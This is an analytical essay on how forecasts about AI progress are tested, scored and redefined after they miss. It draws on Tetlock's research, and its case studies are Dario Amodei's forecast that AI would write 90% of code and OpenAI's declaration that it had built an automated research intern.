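# How predictions about AI progress are redefined after they miss

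## What makes a prediction testable, and how the test can change

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them or what effects they will have, usually by some date. Company heads make them in interviews, researchers in surveys, and volunteers on websites that score forecasts. Governments and investors plan around them. People often cannot agree afterwards whether an AI forecast came true, because the forecaster never said what would count as success, or said it and later applied a different test.

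In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts. These are forecasts whose outcomes are settled, so they can be used to check how reliable the forecasters are.

### From a claim to a test

Testing the prediction that "AI will soon do research" requires an operationalization, which is a choice of something observable to stand for the claim, such as a count of published papers or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems).

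Every forecast about AI needs to define the event it predicts, because "intelligence", "human level" and "research" do not name events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several competing definitions, and small differences between them change the predicted dates considerably. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Wording does not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. But until they agree on the wording, they cannot tell how much of their disagreement is about AI.

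Words for probability also need to be made precise. In *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, Tetlock (2016) reported that "it might happen" covered anything from 9% to 64%, and "a real possibility" anything from 22% to 89%. Both ranges include 50%, so a forecaster who used either phrase can claim afterwards to have thought the event likely if it happened, or unlikely if it didn't.

Turning a prediction into a measurable test always loses some of its meaning. A system can pass an examination and still be useless in the job for which the examination selects people. So when a forecast fails its test, the forecaster is sometimes right to complain that the test was a poor stand-in. But forecasters can make this complaint after any miss, so the complaint alone is weak evidence that the test was flawed. It carries more weight if the forecaster raised the doubt before the result came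 in, and if they would plausibly have raised it after a success.

### Seven elements of a testable prediction

In an invented example, a forecaster says in January 2027 that AI will soon review contracts as well as a lawyer does, and puts the chance at 90%. The written prediction is that, by 31 December 2028, an AI system on public sale will find at least 85% of the errors planted in 200 commercial leases, in one attempt and without human help. Three lawyers with no tie to the seller will judge how many it found. By the deadline, the best system has found 71%. The forecaster could try to turn this miss into a success by changing any one of seven things.

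| Element | What it settles | Before the deadline | After the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system must do | Review contracts | Help a lawyer to review contracts |
| Measure | What the judge counts | Share of planted errors that the system finds | Customers' satisfaction with the reviews |
| Threshold | How much is enough | 85% | 70%, "about the level of a trainee" |
| Scope | Which cases count | All 200 leases | The 120 leases that follow a standard form |
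| Date | When the test closes | 31 December 2028 | Whenever "the 2028 generation" of models is complete |
| Conditions | What help the system gets | One attempt, no human help | Ten attempts, from which a lawyer picks the best |
| Judge | Who decides | Three lawyers with no tie to the seller | The seller's own staff |

Each claim in the last column might be true, and some might be more useful than the original. A law firm, for example, may well care more about satisfied customers than about planted errors. The problem arises when the forecaster presents the new claim as the outcome of the old prediction. Changes to the conditions are probably the hardest to notice, because the score is published under the same name even though more effort went into achieving it.

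Sceptics can also make changes like those in the table to defend a failed prediction of "no". Suppose the system had found 93% of the errors, and a critic had given it a 5% chance of reaching 85%. The critic might now say that the leases were too simple, which changes the scope of the prediction, or that real contract review includes negotiating with the other side, which changes the capability.

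### Updates and redefinitions

Changing a forecast is different from changing its test. An update is a new forecast that replaces an old one while the old one stays on record and still counts. If the forecaster sees slow progress in mid-2028 and drops from 90% to 40%, that is an update, and both figures go into the score. Dan Gardner, a journalist, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock recommended the habit in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Their models were weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, revise them on clear feedback, and rank among the best calibrated of all professions. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

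Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much confidence a forecaster should lose in a theory after a prediction fails. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of their own theory, under which an event has a 90% chance, and gives the remaining 20% to a rival theory, under which the chance is 30%. The chance that the event does not happen is then 10% under the forecaster's theory and 70% under the rival. If it does not happen, the forecaster's confidence in their theory should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 36%.

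A redefinition is a change, made after the prediction, to what counts as the prediction coming true. It can be announced or unannounced. Suppose someone discovers in 2028 that 15 of the "errors" planted in the leases are legally valid. If the forecaster corrects the answer key, dates and explains the correction, and leaves the old wording where readers can find it, anyone who disagrees with the change can still apply the original test. The change is unannounced if a forecaster writes in 2029 that AI now reviews contracts, "as predicted", and cites customer satisfaction. Only readers who check the January 2027 text will see that the measure has changed.

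Changing the test after the result is known deserves less trust, even if the forecaster announces the change, because the forecaster can then choose a test that the prediction passes. An unannounced change may be an honest mistake, since people who misremember their forecast won't notice that they have redefined it. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book on expert forecasters, Collins reports that many of the forecasters remembered giving higher probabilities to the eventual outcomes than they had given.

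### What a changed outcome does to a score

Forecasters usually measure the accuracy of probability forecasts with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who described it in a 1950 paper. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

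Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% each, and six come true. Each hit scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each miss scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% every time. If the forecaster redefines two of the misses as hits, the average becomes (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.17, which is better than 0.25. Dropping those two misses from the list instead would lower the average to 0.21.

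Another forecaster who gave all ten a 60% chance, matching the share that came true, would have scored 0.24 on the true outcomes. Two generous readings can therefore put an overconfident forecaster ahead of a well-calibrated one.

A single miss proves little, because about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should fail. The Brier score is informative only over many questions, and only if the misses are counted.

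### The likeliest year and the middle year

Date forecasts can also be ambiguous, because "my date is 2028" may refer to either the mode or the median. The mode is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The two often differ for AI milestones, since an event can come only a little earlier than expected but can come much later, or never. Here is an invented example of such a distribution, as it might stand at the start of 2027.

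| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |
| 2032 | 6% | 61% |
| 2033 | 5% | 66% |
| Later or never | 34% | |

Suppose a forecast for some event has a mode of 2028 and a median of 2031. If 2028 ends without the event, the forecaster has not missed in any strong sense, because they gave that outcome a 70% chance. A critic who treats the mode as a deadline will wrongly count it as a failure. A forecaster can also exploit the difference by advertising the mode while it attracts attention, then switching to the median when the earlier date passes. Readers of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, need to distinguish the mode from the median, since the year in the title is not its authors' median.

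The median also moves later as time passes without the event. Once 2028 has passed, only the lower rows of the table remain, and they hold 70 points of probability. Half of that is 35 points, which the running total from 2029 onward reaches in 2033. The median is now two years later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet. This is an ordinary update, but to an outsider it looks much like pushing back a failed deadline. Readers can tell the two apart only if the forecaster wrote down the full distribution beforehand.

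### How political experts explained their misses

The best-known evidence on how experts treat their own failures comes from politics. Tetlock's study ran from 1984 to 2004, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. The participants forecast as part of their work and included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) counts 284 participants and about 29,000 predictions, and adds that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000 predictions, which probably counts each probability separately, since every question had three possible answers.

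Tetlock's format left little room for vagueness. As Collins describes it, experts rated each of three outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might ask whether economic growth would fall below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which rewards high probabilities for things that happen and low ones for things that do not.

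The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were most accurate on questions about the next year and came close to guessing at three to five years. Years of experience made no difference, but style of thinking did. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, from "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and doubt them all. Foxes forecast better and also updated better after a surprise, moving about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule prescribed, against 19% for hedgehogs. In the example above, where confidence should fall from 80% to 36%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 54% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%.

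According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison with guessing was unfair, because the questions were hard and a guesser choosing among three fixed answers could never say anything absurd. On Econlib (2005), a reviewer accepted that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but saw no evidence that they are overconfident about their field's core findings. Both points are fair, but neither should reassure AI forecasters much, because dates for new capabilities are controversial questions and usually lie several years out. It is less clear whether technology is as hard to predict as politics. Tetlock and Gardner complain that readers widened the finding from "little better than guessing on many questions" to "all expert forecasts are useless".

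After their misses, the experts had a small stock of defences:

- **It almost happened.** The prediction was a near miss, so it should not count against the forecaster. Tetlock's plain version, in the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), was "It almost went my way".
- **Only the timing was off.** The event will come eventually.
- **It was the right mistake.** Given the stakes, overestimating the danger was wiser than underestimating it.
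- **The period was too short.** Single events are hard to call, but the long-run trend is clear.
- **Nobody can predict such things.** Collins notes that forecasters who began with confidence in their own skill sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end.

A forecaster who wrote "all else equal" has one more way out, since outside a laboratory all else never is.

Several of these changes appeared together in the argument over Iraq, which Tetlock uses as an example in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, an excerpt from the 2005 book. By 2004, the boldest predictions that supporters of the invasion had made about weapons of mass destruction had failed. Some supporters asked for patience, which moves the date. Some said the weapons had gone to Syria, which widens the scope. Others admitted that they had overestimated the arsenal but called it the right mistake,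 and still others pointed to the long-run benefits of removing Saddam Hussein, which replaces the measure.

### When a defence is legitimate

Any of these defences can be true in a given case, but Tetlock found problems with how experts used them. Collins reports that experts often claimed a near miss for themselves, but almost none said a rival's failed prediction deserved the same allowance. Hedgehogs also appealed to long-run trends, but their ideologies differed so widely that only a few of them could be right about where the world was going. When Tetlock adjusted the scoring to give credit for near misses and right mistakes, the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes.

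A forecaster can reasonably say "it almost happened" when independent evidence shows that the outcome was close. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, more than 49% voted for sovereignty, so someone who had expected separation had less reason to discard their view of Quebec politics than if only 30% had. The outcome was still "no", so the near miss doesn't change the forecast's score, only how much the forecaster should now revise their views. It also matters less than people tend to think, because a forecaster who gave separation a 60% chance needs no excuse for one miss, and one who gave it 99% made a large error however close the vote was.

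The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is sound if the forecaster had published a range of dates that gave real weight to the later ones, or if the claim was about the order of events and the date was incidental. Otherwise the forecaster should give a new date, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can never be shown to be wrong. Timing may also have been what mattered most to people who acted on the forecast. For example, a firm that stopped training junior lawyers in 2027 gets little help from a system that arrives in 2033.

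The "right mistake" defends a decision rather than a probability. Preparing for a disaster that has a 20% chance can be sensible if the damage would be great enough, but an honest forecast still gives the chance as 20% and states the possible damage separately. Somebody who said 90% and later appeals to prudence has replaced a claim about how likely the disaster was with a claim about what was wise to do.

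Someone still has to decide whether the prediction came true. Gardner and Tetlock proposed that the two sides in a policy debate specify in advance what outcomes they expect, what evidence will settle the matter, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong". Pre-registration formalizes this idea by recording the prediction and its grading rule in a dated, unalterable form before the outcome is known. Gardner and Tetlock also recognized that arbitration works only if both sides respect the arbiter, including partisans who are certain they are right.

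## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code and gave a deadline, but he did not specify how the forecast would be graded or who would judge it. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, which many programmers use to write code. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, whose president had asked whether AI would let people do far more than they do now or leave them sitting on the sofa with a basic income.

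In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was "three to six months" away. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

He also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, choose the overall design, fit new code to other people's and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained. He expected AI to take over those tasks too eventually but gave no date, so he did not predict that programmers would lose their jobs within a year.

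Amodei attached no probability to the forecast about code. Earlier in the conversation he had said he was 70% or 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, but that was a separate claim. The "may" in the twelve-month part of the code forecast is about as vague as the phrases Tetlock studied, so that part can hardly fail. The first part was wrong if it had not come true by 10 September 2025.

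### What the forecast left open

Amodei specified three of the seven elements of a testable prediction: the capability, the threshold and the date. He did not say whose code he meant, so "the code" could mean all code worldwide, the code at professional software companies, or the code at Anthropic.

He also didn't specify a unit, and the AI's share can vary widely depending on which unit is used. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and an AI system adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts. The AI then writes 90% of the lines without replacing any of the engineer's work. If only the engineer's lines are merged, meaning accepted into the shared code base, the AI's share of merged code is zero. Programmers also count commits, which are saved batches of changes. If the engineer saves the day's work in two commits and the AI saves its scripts in one, the AI's share of commits is a third.

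The forecast also leaves unclear how to count code that humans edit. If a model drafts 50 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them before merging, the AI's share could be 100% or 60%, depending on whether the count is taken before or after the edits. Someone who thinks the 20 rewritten lines were the only hard ones might put it lower still.

### The verdict at six months and Amodei's reply

The trade press read the forecast as a claim about the whole industry. Ross Kelly wrote in ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, just after the six months had passed, that the forecast was nowhere near coming true. Google had said in late 2024 that AI generated over 25% of its code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in April 2025 that AI wrote "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in some of the company's projects.

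Both figures were months old by September, and Kelly conceded that measuring the share across industries would be extremely difficult. Still, Microsoft's share would have had to triple in five months to reach 90%, so the verdict is very probably right for the industry. Kelly also cited a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 46% of developers said they did not trust the accuracy of AI output. That doesn't show how much code AI writes, because developers can distrust a tool and still use it for most of their code.

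Amodei denied that his forecast had failed. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought the forecast was wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

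In the same reply, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, he said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who can edit code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of models. He seems to count editing as part of the 10% left to people, which is the closest he comes to a rule on human editing.

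### Greenblatt's check

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined the October reply that same month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that AI was not writing 90% of Anthropic's code. He judged the forecast on Anthropic alone, which he called a charitable reading. He counted code of the kind that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably as measured by what they commit to the relevant code bases. This included code they would not have bothered to write without AI. He left out code that models produce during their own training, synthetic training data and, probably, one-off scripts that nobody merges.

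By that rule, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If all useful code counted, including single-use scripts, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure.

His evidence was thin. It consisted of Amodei's public remarks, private conversations with Anthropic employees, and a claim of 90% by another employee at a conference, which he rejected. Anthropic had published no figure he could check, and he asked it to put one in an official document and explain how it was measured.

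Greenblatt also tried to measure how wrong the forecast was. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months and about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six. On that assumption, the miss gives a Brier score of 0.42 (0.65²), worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. He now expected the true figure to be nine to fifteen months, or December 2025 to June 2026. He guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. But he had not published a full distribution beforehand, so his own score is a reconstruction too.

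Greenblatt objected less to the missed forecast than to Amodei's failure to admit the miss. Amodei withdrew most of his "absolutely true" claim when he added "on many teams", but he never said clearly that he was correcting himself, and journalists reported the unqualified claim. Greenblatt added that people often misread Amodei, for example by dropping the "may" from the twelve-month part of the forecast.

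### Reassessments in early 2026

Amodei returned to the forecast in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated it as 90% of "the lines of code", a unit he had not named in 2025. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it was in fact more than ten months old. This is an easy slip to make in conversation, but it makes the outcome look closer to the deadline.

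Amodei later called the 90% mark "a very weak criterion" and set out a scale of harder ones: AI writing all of the code, doing 90% of an engineer's tasks (including ones like testing features and writing memos), doing all of those tasks, and finally reducing demand for engineers by 90%. The scale improves on the original forecast because it separates claims that both he and his critics had conflated, but it came almost a year late.

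John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had saved the forecast to mock on its anniversary. But in *Claim Chowder* (2026), posted on 13 March, he wrote that AI may well have generated 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. He thought Amodei had been too glib in one respect, because much of AI's output was software that nobody would otherwise have written. People might still be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, with AI adding perhaps ten times as many. Gruber offered no measurements, so his post is weak evidence for the percentage, though it shows that a sceptic changed his mind.

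### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. Amodei made his forecast the following month.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders had been giving a higher number, 90% or more, because their estimate included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covered only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. The footnote fits Greenblatt's earlier statement that the answer depended on whether scripts counted.

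The latest figure comes from the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 3 November that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. "Contributions" may not be the same unit as merged lines.

Gruber's point about extra code also applies inside Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was 1.6 times the engineer's daily output in 2024. Some of that 20% may have come from the automatic tools rather than people, but an 80% share for Claude is compatible with no fall in human coding. According to the listing documents, average output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warned in June that counting lines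 overstates the gain in productivity.

Figures from outside the leading AI laboratories are older and much lower. In January, Fortune (2026) repeated Microsoft's figure of 30%, gave a similar one for Salesforce, and cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that people in the United States posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Those numbers are probably well out of date. Anthropic found in a separate analysis that the share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, although that doesn't measure how much code the agents write. Commits to GitHub also rose from about 19 million a week in 2025 (about one billion over the year) to about 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making 19 million a week and AI made all the rest, AI's share of commits would be 93%. Both assumptions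 are crude, since AI already made some of the 2025 commits and some of the growth must come from people who commit more often. But these numbers make Gruber's guess look more plausible than it did when he made it.

### Grading the forecast

The forecast can be graded in at least six ways.

| Reading | By 10 September 2025 | Date of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere, by lines | Almost certainly missed | Nobody has measured it; possibly the first half of 2026 |
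| Code at large software companies | Missed, at roughly 20–30% on the figures then available | No evidence of fulfilment so far |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | Missed, at about 50% a month later | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, scripts included | Unclear, perhaps close | By June 2026, on the leaders' estimate |
| Merged lines on some teams at Anthropic | Possibly met | October 2025 at the latest |
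| Useful work at Anthropic | Missed | Not by March 2026 |

In the last row, AI doing 90% of the useful work can be defined as only a tenth of the output existing without it, which means that AI has multiplied output by ten. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. That corresponds to a share of 75%, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Greenblatt had guessed that even a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would less than double its output. Anthropic gave a lower figure for a different measure in September 2026, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code that month, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

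If the forecast is read as referring to merged lines of code at Anthropic, the reading with the best data, AI's share reached 90% eight to twelve months after the deadline. Greenblatt's range of nine to fifteen months also looks slightly early, because the published share for the fourteenth month was still only "more than 80%". Amodei was nevertheless right about the direction and size of the change at his own company, where AI's share rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months.

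### Was the forecast about Anthropic from the start?

Amodei's defenders can point out that he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside the company. Anthropic was also one of the few places where he could know the share of code written by AI, since nobody could count all the code in the world. Anthropic was not an obviously easy case to choose, because code for AI research is less routine than code for an online shop, although its staff had early access to the models and good reason to use them.

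The rest of the answer suggests that Amodei meant code in general, not just Anthropic's. He had been asked about AI's effect on jobs in general. He spoke of "a world" in which AI writes the code and of what "the programmer" would still do, then said that the same would happen in every industry. An audience at a foreign-policy think tank had no reason to think he meant one company's code base. "What we are finding" cannot have meant that Anthropic was already close to 90%, because its share had been in the low single digits a few weeks earlier. In the remarks that Greenblatt collected, Amodei first tied the number to Anthropic in September 2025, just as the six months ran out.

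In his October reply, Amodei said that some people thought the forecast was wrong, then named places where it held. He didn't quite claim that he had meant Anthropic all along. Choosing the places after the results are in changes the forecast's scope, and almost any forecast about a technology that spreads unevenly will come true somewhere first. He was open about which companies he was now talking about, but he did not say that this was narrower than the original claim. The March statement could be read as applying only to Anthropic, but on balance that reading looks like a redefinition after a miss.

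Some critics also changed the test. Those who called the forecast false because Anthropic still employed its engineers were judging a prediction about jobs that Amodei had not made, and he was right to object. The complaint that much of the new code is additional to what people would have written anyway is stronger, because he was answering a question about employment. But his forecast was about who would write the code, not how much human work it would replace.

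The forecast missed even if it is narrowed to Anthropic. In October 2025, AI was still writing far less than 90% of the company's merged lines, so calling the forecast "absolutely true" also required counting scripts that nobody merges, or counting only the teams that had reached 90%. Amodei could have made an ordinary update by publishing the company-wide share that month and naming a later date for 90%.

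## OpenAI's deadline for an automated research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that they were aiming for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike Amodei's forecast, which included a percentage, each goal named only a job title and a month. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met, and in the same announcement it said what it meant by a research intern.

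### What OpenAI promised

Altman and Pachocki hedged the dates. "We may be completely wrong about them", they said in the livestream, as quoted in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*. Altman wrote afterwards that the company "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling the September date "plausible". Nobody gave a probability, so the forecast cannot be given a Brier score.

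Pachocki came closest to defining the intern. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a news account of the livestream, reports that he described it as a system that could speed up researchers' work significantly by using a very large amount of computing. OpenAI could have tested this by comparing how fast research moved with and without the system, but Pachocki did not say how large a speed-up would count as significant. Only the month was specific, although The Information, a technology news site, called the goal a "very specific prediction". "Research intern" could mean an undergraduate who cleans data or a doctoral student who spends the summer on their own project.

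### How the definition developed

In March 2026 Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that people would be able to delegate to the intern tasks "that would take a person a few days", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. This changed the test from the intern's effect on researchers to the length of the tasks it could be given.

In April, a podcast host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know when it had succeeded (*OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026). He distinguished the intern from the full researcher by "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or by how specific its instructions had to be. He said an intern could take a particular idea for improving a model and carry it out. He did not expect any system in 2026 to act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment" (the problem of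 making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, implied a different test in July. When The Information asked him about progress towards the goal, he said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This was the only version of the test that compared the system with human interns, though it relied only on his own preference.

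OpenAI declared success on 6 September in its report *Research acceleration* (2026), which officially defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The report added that these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of the September wording was not new. Pachocki had mentioned "a few days" six months before the deadline, and "well-defined" is close to what he said in April about specific ideas. So OpenAI did not invent an easy test in September to claim it had met a goal it had missed. But "mostly autonomously" had become "under human direction", which allows much more help. OpenAI also left out a success rate, so "can carry out" could describe a system that finishes 1 of 20 three-day tasks or one that finishes 19.

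### What the published figures measure

OpenAI supported its claim mainly with data on agents, AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. It published a second set of figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table combines the September figures with November figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The task lengths are estimates of how many hours a person would need.

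| Figure | Period (2026) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Mid-August | Usage |
| Agent use worth over $600 a day for the median researcher | Mid-August | Usage |
| Agent use worth $2,400 a day for the median researcher | October | Usage |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | August | Research activity |
| Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention | Six months to July | How often successes needed help |
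| 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided, up from 23% in March | October | Success |
| 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided, up from 13% in March | October | Success |
| Unaided completion of 79% for monitoring training runs, 25% for code that serves models to users | August to October | Success |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for 16 hours overnight and achieves nothing still adds two agent-workdays to the total. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure does not count discoveries or successful experiments. However, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

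The dollar figures have a similar weakness. They are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents get no more done. The number of experiments measures research more directly, but OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would let people run more experiments without help from agents.

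The success figures are more relevant to the definition. To produce the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Research acceleration*, someone explained that OpenAI had sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. OpenAI excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain of the outcome. If agents fail more often on tasks whose results are hard to judge, excluding these cases would inflate the success rate.

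More than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, even if every task eventually succeeded. According to the November figures, the unaided share was 13% in March and 35% in October.

Neither band reaches the three working days, or 24 hours, in OpenAI's own definition. The longest tasks for which OpenAI described results in words take a person at most eight hours. Its September chart also left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so task lengths that researchers rarely delegated could be missing. The evidence for longer tasks is mostly anecdotal. For instance, Pachocki said in March that AI could do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding.

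### Why the success rate rose

The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall rate even if agents never improved. Suppose agents still complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for serving models. If monitoring makes up a tenth of all tasks and serving code makes up the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and monitoring grows to half of all tasks, the rate rises to 52%.

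OpenAI's agents almost certainly improved over those seven months, since the company released several stronger models. Researchers probably also gave the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. The published averages combine both effects, so they don't show how much the agents improved. OpenAI could measure that by repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months.

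The unaided rate can also understate what agents can do. In the summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), TechRadar wrote that agents "fail 75%" of the coding tasks in the lowest category. That 75% includes tasks an agent finished after one hint from a researcher. Human interns also ask questions, and OpenAI has not published how often they finish a day's work without asking any.

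Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a harsher conclusion from the November data. He estimated OpenAI's time horizon, the length of task that its agents complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, his figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes on real tasks, compared with roughly 27 hours based on benchmark scores. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, though Naam answers this objection in an addendum. A single intervention also made a task count against the agents. Still, a system that people could leave alone for days on most tasks would have scored far higher.

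Whether OpenAI met its goal therefore depends on which description one uses:

- **A system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days, with human direction.** OpenAI probably had this by September, at least for some tasks, but it didn't publish the figure that would show it.
- **A system that works mostly autonomously for days.** The November data suggest that this was not yet true of most tasks, even ones that take a person less than a day.
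- **A system that significantly speeds up researchers.** In September OpenAI offered an impression that "many of us have internally". In November it added a survey in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That suggests a large effect, but opinions about a hypothetical trade are not a measurement of research speed.

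### One company in every role

The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI alone had chosen the goal, defined it, measured progress toward it and judged whether it had been met. Its writer thought the metrics were probably accurate but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check them.

The objection is right about the process. OpenAI published its definition after it had the results, chose which figures to release, and has an obvious commercial interest in having met a goal it announced publicly. The claim may still be true, but readers have to trust, for example, that the AI classifier did not mark failed tasks as successes.

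OpenAI's staff replied by stressing how much the company had disclosed. No law required it to release any of these numbers, and several are unflattering, such as the share of successes that needed help. In the discussion on LessWrong, an employee who had joined the week before hoped this level of transparency would become standard, and others on the team asked rival companies to publish similar data. Naam, who thinks influential forecasts exaggerate what AI can do, agreed that OpenAI had "set the bar for transparency" and criticized Anthropic for releasing less.

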